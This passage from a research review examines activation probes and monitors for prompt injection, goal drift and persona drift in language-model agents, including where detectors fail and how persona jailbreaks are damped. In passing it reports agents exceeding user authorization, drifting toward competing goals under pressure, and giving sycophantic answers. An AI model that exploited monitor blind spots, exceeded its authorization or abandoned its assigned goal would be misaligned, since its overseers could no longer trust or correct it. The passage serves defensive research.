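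Some of that performance may come from other cues. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only position in the conversation and text length. It scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test without using the model's activations. Attacks in the benchmark come at predictable points and make tool results longer, so position and length can help identify them. Kale and Vishwanath report that such metadata perfectly separated the two classes in an earlier test on a web agent, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026).

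Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. In applications seen during training, the median AUC of ordinary probes fell from 0.99 to 0.87, and the probes flagged 80% of the clean twins at the default threshold. Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and harmless lookalikes of the attacks to the training data and used a different linear classifier. These changes raised the AUC against clean twins to 0.98 and cut false alarms on them to 17%. Part of the gain in AUC came from the new classifier, which reached 0.92 with the original training data.

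TaskTracker's training pairs resemble clean twins, since each poisoned text has a clean copy with the same task. Kale and Vishwanath improved their probe without subtracting anything when the monitor runs, so TaskTracker's accuracy may come more from its matched examples than from its deltas. But matching has limits. In applications absent from training, the improved probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text at the default threshold, while the ordinary probe flagged 95%.

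A direct test would be to train three classifiers on the same examples: one on h(task + document), one on Δ, and one on both activations concatenated. The third classifier can learn how much of the reference to subtract, including none of it. If the third classifier did no better than the first on new user tasks, the reference activation would be unnecessary.

### Noticing an instruction and adopting it

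An alarm from TaskTracker doesn't show whether the model has adopted the new task. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the poisoned examples without the template and had GPT-4 check the answers. They sorted the attacks into those the model carried out, those it openly rejected and those it didn't mention. The average distances were similar in all three groups. The alarm may still be enough for security, since the developer can discard the document whether or not the model carried out the attack.

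TaskTracker's signal depends on whether the context makes a sentence look like an instruction to the model, not simply on whether the sentence is an imperative. The researchers asked Mixtral to summarise 1,000 real chat logs, which contain many requests. The average distance was 1.15 when the prompt said only that the text was a conversation, and 0.54 when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions inside it. For comparison, clean documents averaged 0.55 and poisoned ones 1.57. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal tracks which instructions the model is likely to follow. Their own comparison of obeyed and rejected attacks supports a narrower reading, that the model has processed something as an instruction.

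The template may blur the difference further, because it uses one list for both requests "received" and requests the model is "going to execute". But the template can't be the whole explanation, because probes worked without it.

Some instructions in outside text are useful. For example, a grammar tool may return "use active voice for clarity" to an assistant that is editing a letter. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise TaskTracker and similar detectors for treating such guidance as an attack. Their detector sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions. By Abdelnabi and colleagues' definition, even the grammar advice breaks the separation between data and commands. Developers whose tools routinely return guidance will probably find that definition too strict.

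Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it. Both probes use attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. For each attention head (a unit that computes one set of these weights), they measured how much of the last token's attention went to the developer's instructions rather than the outside data.

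On a sentiment classification task, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks with the weakest developer prompt and all 500 with the two strongest. A detector that rejected every input with an injection would have blocked these resisted attacks needlessly. Qin and colleagues required both probes to agree, and so rejected only 12.4% of the resisted attacks under the weakest prompt, while 1.6% of all attacks got through and succeeded.

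The two probes had nearly perpendicular weights, which Qin and colleagues take as evidence that noticing and obeying are separate processes inside the model. The angle is weak evidence, because each probe uses a limited selection of heads, and any two sets of weights with little overlap are nearly perpendicular. The difference in what the probes predict is stronger evidence.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to tell whether a sentence was an instruction or material to process, using prompts in which the wording stayed the same and only its role changed. The probes scored 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B even when the formatting cues were reversed between training and testing. The researchers then replaced the part of one prompt's activation that lies along the direction separating the two roles with the same part from a prompt calling for a different tool. This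 never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but it did in 82–98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. In these prompts, a probe could read the role at earlier layers than those where changing it had much effect on the action.

A model's activations can show that it has been exposed to an attack even when it goes on to obey the attack. This exposure signal can be useful even if it doesn't predict what the agent will do. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections repeatedly and kept the versions that fooled the agent. Their probe still detected these on Qwen3-8B with an AUC of 0.999. They then used the probe to trigger a short passage of reasoning that reminded the agent to resist injected instructions. On difficult tasks, this reduced successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the passage on every turn worked about as well against attacks, but success on ordinary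 tasks fell to 54.3%, compared with 69.1% when the probe triggered it.

Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, reached a similar conclusion about warnings of harmful actions. They reported negative results for all three methods they tested across three model families. A developer who wants to predict obedience should train and test on whether the model obeyed, as Qin and colleagues did, because training on whether the model was exposed to the text only rewards detecting the text.

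### A trusted starting point

TaskTracker assumes that the user's task is trustworthy. An attack already in the user's message or the system prompt affects the activations both before and after the new text, so it largely cancels out in the comparison, as does a persona set by the opening message. The method also can't distinguish a malicious switch of task from a legitimate one, such as a user asking for a translation after a summary. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest running the detector only when outside data arrives.

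When an agent reads many documents, its monitor needs a rule for updating the reference state. If the monitor misses an injection in the second document and then uses the state after that document as the reference for the third, the reference will include the injected task. Keeping the state after the original request as the reference avoids this, but the difference then includes the effects of all the legitimate information the agent has received since. TaskTracker's training examples covered only one step from task to document, so a developer would need to train on longer histories before trusting either rule.

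Another option is to measure the activation's total movement, which doesn't depend on any one reading being clean. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes attacks in which a user builds trust over several turns and then escalates. It adds up the distances the activation moves during a conversation and finds a much larger total in these attacks than in harmless conversations. Five features based on such movement improved detection. This is the closest evidence here that measuring change helps detection, but it concerns attacks by the user rather than injected documents, and a harmless conversation that often changes subject could also produce a large total.

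### Goal drift without an injection

An agent can also lose track of its task with no outside instruction. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, as when an agent keeps searching for information it already has. This drift doesn't start at any single document, so it isn't obvious when to record the "before" activations.

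*Goal-Drift Probes* (2026) avoids this problem by reading the activations at each step instead of how they change between steps. It applied linear probes to Qwen2.5-7B as the model worked on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The probes predicted whether an attempt would fail with an AUC of 0.989 three steps ahead. They also identified the type of task with 83.4% accuracy, averaged equally over the types.

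Step number could explain much of this. If failed attempts tend to run longer, an activation that encodes only the step number would still predict failure. The researchers therefore removed the part of the activations linearly related to the step number and trained on the remainder. The AUC stayed at 0.939 or above at every layer. This control is also a subtraction, but it subtracts the typical activation at that step rather than the same agent's earlier state. It removes only linear traces of the step number, so nonlinear ones could remain.

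On two newly collected sets of attempts, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.91, which is probably a better guide to performance in practice than 0.989. The probes also worked on Llama-3-8B, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98.

But predicting failure is different from detecting a changed goal, because an agent that is still looking for the right mug may fail to find it. The directions for different kinds of failure had cosine similarities of at least 0.79, and the researchers interpret them as one "about-to-fail" axis. A probe for goal drift would need examples of the agent succeeding at the wrong task and failing at the right one. The task-type probe may be a better starting point, since a monitor could compare the probe's reading with the task the user assigned.

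Labels for such examples are hard to obtain. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) measures drift from behaviour, by giving agents an investment goal and then pressuring them to pursue a competing one. All the agents drifted to some extent, though less when the goal was strongly worded. The scores count both actions (making investments that depart from the assigned goal) and inaction (failing to sell investments that served the competing goal).

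Even when drift is visible in an agent's actions, its cause may be unclear. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that exceed what the user has permitted. Three language models judged 600 such cases from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Qwen models. Their agreement on the reasons for the failures was only 0.085, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on those reasons would have little reliable signal to learn from, whether it read the activations themselves or the changes in them.

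## Do personas and instructions fade gradually or change with a single message?

A score that compares each turn with the previous one detects a sudden switch of persona but misses a slow fade, so the best baseline depends on which happens. Researchers have found both patterns, as well as models whose behaviour had already shifted by the time it was first measured.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how close a model is to its default persona. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, which gave 1,200 answers per role.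 A second language model checked whether each answer took on the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

They averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They also collected answers to the same questions with no role, or with a prompt such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is

v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

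The second mean includes only roles that the model played fully. The projection of an activation onto v (its component along that direction) is a level, as with a persona vector. It is high when the model is close to its default persona and low when the model is far from it.

The axis also appears in an analysis that doesn't use the default assistant. Lu and colleagues calculated the direction along which the role vectors differ most, and its cosine similarity with v was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Steering along the axis also changed behaviour. When they prompted Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

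### Average paths and individual paths

Lu and colleagues tracked the level in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user. In coding and writing conversations, the level drifted slightly but stayed in the normal range for the assistant. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, the average level fell much further. All three models tested showed this pattern, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

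These curves are averages for each turn number, so they can't show whether individual conversations changed gradually. Suppose ten conversations start at 2.0 and each drops to 1.0 in a single turn, the first at turn 2, the second at turn 3, and so on up to turn 11. The average would fall steadily, by 0.1 per turn.

The case studies include both gradual changes and changes with a single message. In one, a simulated user in distress grows attached to Llama. The level declines slowly, and the model eventually supports the user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, the first message tells Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The level is low from the start, falls when the user asks about the broker's background, and rises when the user asks for ordinary explanations. After several such requests, the level is back in the normal range, and Qwen then refuses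 to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues chose these conversations as examples, so the conversations don't show how common each kind of change is.

A low level also predicts more harmful answers. The researchers built 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests. The level at the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers at the second turn, which accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in that rate. The role itself also matters. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A start-of-conversation score is always 0 at the first turn, so only the level could have predicted the harmful answers.

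### Capping the level

Lu and colleagues then used the axis to intervene. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the projection:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is a vector of length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. If τ is 5 and the projection is 8, the difference is 3, and the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the difference is −2, and the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v to the activation, which raises the projection to 5.

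Capping helped only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once. Their best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections from the answers they had collected, which was close to the default assistant's average. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that use a persona, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and the cap using these same tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts.

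Capping needs no earlier measurement of the projection, so it works against a persona installed by the first message. If that message puts the projection at −4 and τ is 5, capping raises the projection to 5. A rule that only stopped the projection from falling more than 2 below its opening value would set the floor at −6, so it would not counter the jailbreak.

### What the latest message predicts

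Lu and colleagues also asked what moves a model along the axis. They converted 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning, and used linear regression to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The embeddings predicted this position well, with an R² (the share of variance a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly, with an R² of 0.10. Replies tended to be high on the axis after technical questions, editing requests and practical how-to questions, and low after emotional disclosures, requests for a particular author's voice and pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature.

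Lu and colleagues conclude that the level depends mainly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. The low R² for the change adds little to that conclusion, because a model with no memory at all would also produce it. Suppose that the level at turn t is

level(t) = m(t) + e(t)

where m(t) is the effect of the latest message, with variance a, and e(t) is independent noise, with variance b. The previous reply has no influence. Users tend to stay on a subject, so the effects of neighbouring messages have a correlation ρ. The latest message then predicts the level with an R² of a/(a + b).

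The change is m(t) − m(t−1) + e(t) − e(t−1), which has variance 2[a(1 − ρ) + b]. Its covariance with m(t) is a(1 − ρ). Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

R² for the change = a(1 − ρ)² / (2[a(1 − ρ) + b])

With a = 0.65, b = 0.35 and ρ = 0.6, the R² is 0.65 for the level and about 0.09 for the change, close to the reported values. The table keeps a and b the same and varies ρ. Its last column shows results for a regression that uses both the latest message and the one before it.

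| Correlation between neighbouring messages (ρ) | R² for level | R² for change, latest message | R² for change, both messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The latest message predicts the change poorly because it contains little information about the model's starting state, and because the change is a difference between two replies and so includes the noise from both. Even without noise, the R² for the change would be (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring messages. This is at most one half when ρ is positive.

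The regression is evidence against one kind of memory, in which each message adds a push to the existing level. If that were happening, the latest message would predict the change in level well and the level itself poorly. Weaker memory is still possible, and a researcher could test for it by adding the previous reply's level to the regression. Without memory, this addition should not improve the prediction. In practice it might anyway, because the previous level could make up for context that the embedding leaves out.

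A gradual decline doesn't prove memory either. As Lu and colleagues note, each user message depends on the conversation so far. If a user sounds a little more distressed at every turn, a memoryless model's level will fall slowly because the messages change slowly. A better experiment would keep the final message the same and vary what came before it.

### Holding the question fixed

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, ran an experiment of this kind on behaviour. They studied hallucination (false answers), refusal and sycophancy (siding with the user) in three open-weight models. For each behaviour, they marked every reply as showing it or not, then added two probabilities:

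trace = P(present | present before) + P(absent | absent before)

The trace is the sum of the probabilities that each type of reply is followed by another of the same type. It equals 1 if the previous reply makes no difference, and the average was 1.31. Refusal persisted most. On one dataset, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after answering, for a trace of 1.57 (0.90 + 0.67). Hallucination persisted least, with traces of 1.12 and 1.13.

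But the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, and even a model with no memory of earlier turns would refuse two similar harmful requests in a row. When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. This fits their explanation that history has less influence when the topic keeps changing, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model treats similar questions similarly.

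They therefore kept the question the same in Llama-3.1-8B and varied the preceding state. Adding their reported percentages gives traces of 1.03 to 1.20. The two refusal datasets had traces of 1.17 and 1.05, compared with 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The main figures average three models, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that refusal appeared to persist mostly because the questions were similar, and to a lesser extent because of the model's own last reply.

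Simhi and colleagues also compared the average activations of replies with and without each behaviour. The angle between them was 34–67 degrees for refusal and only 6–14 degrees for hallucination. Across models and datasets, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). When a model switched behaviour, its activation rotated only 77% of the way on average. Simhi and colleagues see this as a "geometric trap" in which the model keeps a trace of its earlier state. However, models may tend to switch on borderline questions, which would produce intermediate activations even if no trace of the earlier state remained.

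The previous turn had the most influence, but the two turns before it had some too. If this also holds for activations, a monitor that measures only the level may underestimate a switch during the turn when it happens.

### How an instruction fades

The evidence for gradual fading is strongest when the text after the prompt stays the same. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and compared the activations along that passage. This comparison uses a matched run, a second pass through the model that differs only in the thing under study. Here only the prompt differed, so any difference in the activations had to come from it.

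The difference shrank approximately as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. If α is 0.6, doubling the text after the prompt leaves about two thirds of the difference, and ten times as much text leaves a quarter. Most of the loss therefore comes early, but the difference doesn't disappear at any single point.

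Xiang attributes the fading to attention. If a model attended equally to every token, a prompt of P tokens followed by t others would get P/(P + t) of the attention, which shrinks as the conversation grows. Trained models don't attend equally, but when Xiang increased the attention to the prompt enough to cancel this dilution, the fading stopped or reversed.

In a real conversation, the model writes much of the later text itself. A persona that affects every reply leaves examples that the model can keep imitating after the prompt's direct influence has faded. An instruction that rarely comes up leaves no such examples, so it may fade more easily. Xiang's experiments also used small models and at most about 2,000 tokens of later text.

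*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) studied drift in much larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, four language models that hadn't seen the persona's instructions rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms. The researchers measured drift by comparing each rating with the first one from the same conversation.

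They used this score to decide when to remind the model of its persona, but found no evidence that this worked better than reminders on a fixed schedule. The content of the reminder mattered more. Repeating the whole persona reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a general two-sentence reminder by 22–27%. When a monitor model compared the ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had changed, drift fell by 87%. Leins and colleagues caution that they didn't test the parts of this last method separately. Still, if a persona fades slowly, a reminder a few messages early or late should make little difference, while a monitor that can see which traits have faded knows what to correct.

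### Drift that starts at the beginning

Long coding sessions show a different pattern. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points, they copied the session so far, added an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and discarded the copy afterwards. They also asked the question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 is fully assistant-like, such as an answer that disclaims personal preferences. Drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

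They tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 agent steps. Averaged over 12 points (one for Kimi K2.6), the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. To find the onset, they also sampled the early part of the session more densely for four models from Anthropic:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
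| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step, and Sonnet 4.6 changed between steps 5 and 25. With only 25 answers per condition, most of the later changes are within the margin of error. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5 across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. It also barely changed when the software compressed the older context into a summary.

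Ding and colleagues then replaced the real session with a shuffled version or an unrelated session and found about the same gap. The models were apparently responding to the kind of text they were given rather than to the particular history. This also explains how drift can start so early, since a small amount of such text may be enough.

The size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. The average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.165 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, but different judges gave values from −0.116 to 0.166. The ranking of the models varied less between judges. Newer models also differed widely with the Sonnet judge, with gaps of 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

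The drift could also end abruptly. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that reminded the model it is an AI assistant without preferences and gave an example of a one-line answer. Sonnet 5's score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges in the same format about unrelated topics, such as unit conversion, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the effect came from the interruption.

When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis, its projection onto the axis recovered but its behaviour did not, and the judge's score fell by 0.24. They steered at a single layer, while Lu and colleagues had needed several, so this is weak evidence against capping. It does show that a model can give abnormal answers while its projection is normal. Monitoring the axis also assumes that the axis keeps the same meaning throughout a conversation, and factuality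 directions don't always do so.

### Sudden breaks

A small exploratory experiment with Llama-3.1-70B found sharper changes. It used 26 long dialogues, 14 with an instruction never to use contractions and 12 with a safety instruction under adversarial pressure. The model broke its instruction in 21 dialogues. In 20 of those, the transition looked sharp, and it most often happened around turn 10.

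This is weak evidence that the internal change was sudden. The activation readings were five turns apart, so a change spread over four turns would have looked like a single step. A reply also either contains a contraction or it doesn't, so the behaviour can look abrupt even if its cause builds up slowly. If an instruction's influence fades as Xiang describes, the model may follow the instruction until a competing habit becomes stronger, then suddenly break it.

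A clearer test is to change something at a known turn. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes conversations in which a new user takes over after two messages, such as a mother replacing her child. A probe on layer 20 of Llama-3.2-3B predicted the user's age group. In 48 conversations the new user announced the switch, and the prediction changed almost immediately. In another 48 the switch was unannounced, and the prediction took an average of 0 to 2 turns to change, depending on the new user's age group.

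Some of this apparent speed may come from the scoring, which stopped at the first turn where the probe was correct. In the unannounced conversations, the probe always detected switches to an adolescent immediately. But in one switch from a child to an adult, it predicted "adolescent" before "adult", so it may be biased towards that label when the evidence is mixed. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that a model's representation of its user always changes slowly.

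### Models talking to each other

Conversations between language models often settle into a stable pattern, or attractor state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and tracked the text embeddings of their replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, the embeddings of its replies started close to those of other models and gradually moved to a separate region. This gradual movement is an average over topics, so individual debates may have moved more abruptly.

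The researchers then paired different models and measured how far each one moved from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Haiku debated five other models, but the figure for nano comes from one partner, GPT-4o mini. The models also moved far in directions that didn't lead towards their partner's endpoint, so the pairings did more than blend two styles.

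Ko and Geiping also describe a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with very few words. A monitor can't use the model's usual state with human users as the baseline for these conversations, because the usual state depends on the partner and the length of the conversation. Ko and Geiping measured text, so activations could change differently.

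### Matching the reference to the change

| Pattern | Example | Reference that shows it best | Reference likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fade | An assigned persona over 28 messages | Start of the conversation | Previous turn |
| Sudden, lasting switch | An unannounced new user | Previous turn for the timing, start of the conversation for whether it lasts | A recent average, once it has absorbed the new state |
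| Present from the start | The insider-trading broker; Sonnet 4.5 in a coding session | Usual value or a matched run | Start of the conversation and previous turn |
| Level follows each message | Movement along the Assistant Axis | Usual value, or what the latest message predicts | Start of the conversation, which also reacts to harmless changes of subject |
| Gradual approach to a stable state | Two copies of one model in a debate | Start of the conversation | Previous turn |

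When the level changes with each message, a start-of-conversation score is most likely to raise false alarms. For example, a user who asks for help with code and then for a poem may lower the level without lasting change in the model. Waiting a turn or two would remove some of these alarms, but the model may give a harmful answer in a single turn.

A matched run can reveal drift that was present from the start, but it requires an extra pass through the model, and the result depends on the comparison text. Ding and colleagues found an average gap of 0.68 when they compared real sessions with a nearly empty context, and 0.20 when they used standard filler text. Comparing against a usual value takes less compute, but that value should be specific to the model. On the same coding session, Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83 and Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, so a threshold based on one would be wrong for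 the other.

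## Can what the context predicts be separated from what is new?

The first turn and the previous turn give only a rough estimate of what the present reading should be. A trained network can make a better estimate from the whole context, and whatever it can't predict may be a sign of change. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues apply this idea to entire activations with a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier activations and a part that is new. In their experiments, the larger events in a text showed up in the predictable part, while the new part mostly followed individual words. The new part may therefore not be the best place to look for a switch of persona or task.

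### What standard sparse autoencoders assume

A sparse autoencoder approximates the activation x_t by Dz_t, where the code z_t lists the strength of each feature and the dictionary D holds one direction per feature. Training minimises

Σ_t [‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λR(z_t)]

Here λ sets the weight of R, the penalty for using many features. No term connects one token to another.

Lubana and colleagues interpret this sum as a probability calculation. Minimising it gives the most probable codes under the prior

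P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z_1)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

A product like this describes independent events, such as repeated throws of a die. Under this prior, a chemistry feature that is active on one word is no more likely than usual to be active on the next. The prior is also the same at every position, which implies that about as many features should be active at token 5 as at token 500.

Activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B fit neither assumption. The number of dimensions needed to describe them rose steadily with position in the text, while it stayed almost constant for an artificial signal with unchanging statistics. Earlier tokens can also explain 80% of the variance, which is further evidence against independence. The November 2025 preprint gives this figure for up to 100 tokens, while Lubana and colleagues' ICLR 2026 version gives it for 500. The number of tokens matters because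 a larger set of directions captures more variance by chance. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 100 random directions would capture about 4% of the variance and 500 would capture about 22%, both far below 80%.

The autoencoder's fixed number of active features creates another problem for a monitor. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many directions as the autoencoder has active features, some nearly identical activations must get different codes. A monitor that counts how many features have turned on or off could therefore report a change when the model's state is nearly the same.

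### How the split works

Temporal Feature Analysis writes each activation as a sum of two parts, which should be at right angles to each other:

x_t = Dz_p,t + Dz_n,t

Here z_p is the predictable code and z_n is the novel code. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and gives each earlier one a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The resulting weighted average gives the predictable code. The method then subtracts Dz_p from the current activation, and an ordinary sparse encoder describes the remainder with a few features, which form the novel code.

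This example leaves out the encoding. Suppose two earlier activations are (4, 0) and (6, 0) and get equal weights. The predictable part is their average, (5, 0). If the current activation is (5, 2), the novel part is (0, 2).

Training adjusts the attention layer and the dictionary together to minimise the average of

‖x_t − D(z_p,t + z_n,t)‖² + λR(z_n,t)

The penalty applies only to the novel code, so it is cheaper to represent something through the context whenever the context contains it.

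"Predictable" is a slightly misleading name, because the current activation helps to set the attention weights. The layer finds a mixture of past activations that resembles the current one, rather than forecasting it in advance. If a user abruptly returns to a subject from ten turns earlier, the old activations on that subject could account for much of the new one, and the return would look predictable. A true forecast would require training the layer without access to the current activation.

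### What each part contains

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. Its normalised reconstruction error was 0.139 to 0.152 on stories, web text and code, in the same range as that of the best standard sparse autoencoder. A version with only the prediction layer had a much higher error, of 0.34 to 0.38.

They also used a Fourier transform to separate the slow and fast signals in the activations. The transform rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, some rising and falling over many tokens and others changing from token to token. They split these waves at the frequency that put half of the signal's energy on each side. They then compared each code with both halves using a similarity score from 0 to 1, which is high when tokens that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other.

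| | Predictable part | Novel part | Standard sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reconstruction's norm (length) | 74–81% | 20–26% | – |
| Variance explained | 11–17% | 64–66% | 60–79% |
| Similarity to slow signal | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Similarity to fast signal | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The first two rows are consistent because length is measured from zero and variance from the average. In the series 10.1, 9.9, 10.2, 9.8, the constant 10 accounts for nearly all of each number's size but none of the variance. Likewise, the predictable part can make up most of an activation's length while explaining little of how activations differ.

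The last two rows matter more for monitoring. Standard autoencoder features follow the fast signal more closely than the slow one, so a monitor that tracks changes in these features will mostly detect changes in the words.

### Stories, ambiguous sentences and dialogue

To test whether the codes reflect events, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear event boundaries. In one, two girls look at the night sky, then one of them opens a laptop and the text turns into Python code. The researchers compared the codes of every pair of tokens in each story. The predictable codes were much more similar for tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events. The novel codes and those from standard autoencoders generally had low similarity even within an event.

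Clustering the tokens of simple children's stories gave a similar result. Clusters of the predictable codes roughly matched a story's events, whereas clusters of the standard codes mostly grouped tokens by word, such as occurrences of "and" from different parts of the story.

The predictable code changes slowly partly because of the method: it is an average over the past, and averages change slowly whatever the text contains. A running average of ordinary features would also look smooth, and the main experiments don't include one for comparison. But smoothness alone doesn't explain why the groups match events. A running average would blur each boundary across its window, whereas an attention layer can stop using the old event as soon as the new one begins. The layer's attention weights formed blocks that corresponded to smaller events within the stories.

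The evidence from garden-path sentences is weaker. These are sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The researchers used 50 of them and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". Grouping words by their predictable codes gave the correct reading, while grouping them by the standard codes suggested the misleading one. The researchers also measured how similar the verb's code was to the codes of the subject and the object. For the predictable part, these similarities were nearly the same in both versions. The researchers see this as a sign that the predictable part keeps the possible readings open, but a code that was insensitive to the ambiguity would give the same result.

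The dialogue test used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats. On a two-dimensional map of the tokens, only the predictable codes clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's and early tokens from late ones. In one conversation, the predictable codes traced a smooth path with a winding score of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the novel and standard codes. The method was trained on a base model but still worked on the chat-tuned version. But most of the excerpts contained only one turn and none had more than four, so they can't be used to tell whether the predictable part would follow a persona as it fades over a long conversation.

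One experiment changed the model's state directly, using the random walks of Park and colleagues, from which a model learns an arbitrary map of words. The predictable part clearly recovered the map. When the researchers replaced the last token's representation with that of another word on the map, the model's next-word predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. None of the other codes made such an edit possible.

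### A new word is not a new state

A rare name can be highly novel without changing the model's persona or task, and a switch of persona can begin with ordinary words. The invented readings below show the difference. The persona score comes from projecting the predictable part onto a direction such as the Assistant Axis.

| Point in the conversation | Size of novel part | Persona score from predictable part |
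|---|---|---|
| An ordinary word | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| A rare place name | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| First word after a switch of persona | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 tokens after the switch | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 200 tokens after the switch | 1.0 | 0.7 |

An alarm set to go off when novelty exceeds 2 would flag the place name and miss the switch. The novel part also returns to normal soon after the switch, much as a previous-turn score does, because the new persona's words are now part of the context.

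A lasting state is part of what the context makes predictable, so a monitor for changes of state should track the predictable part rather than discard it as old information. The monitor can then measure how far that part has moved from an earlier reading. Separating out the new part removes word-level scatter before the subtraction, which lowers W, the variance within a conversation from the earlier discussion of noise in change scores.

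Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use a simpler split in which the same problem follows from the algebra. They write each activation as the average over its turn plus a remainder:

x_t = x̄ + (x_t − x̄)

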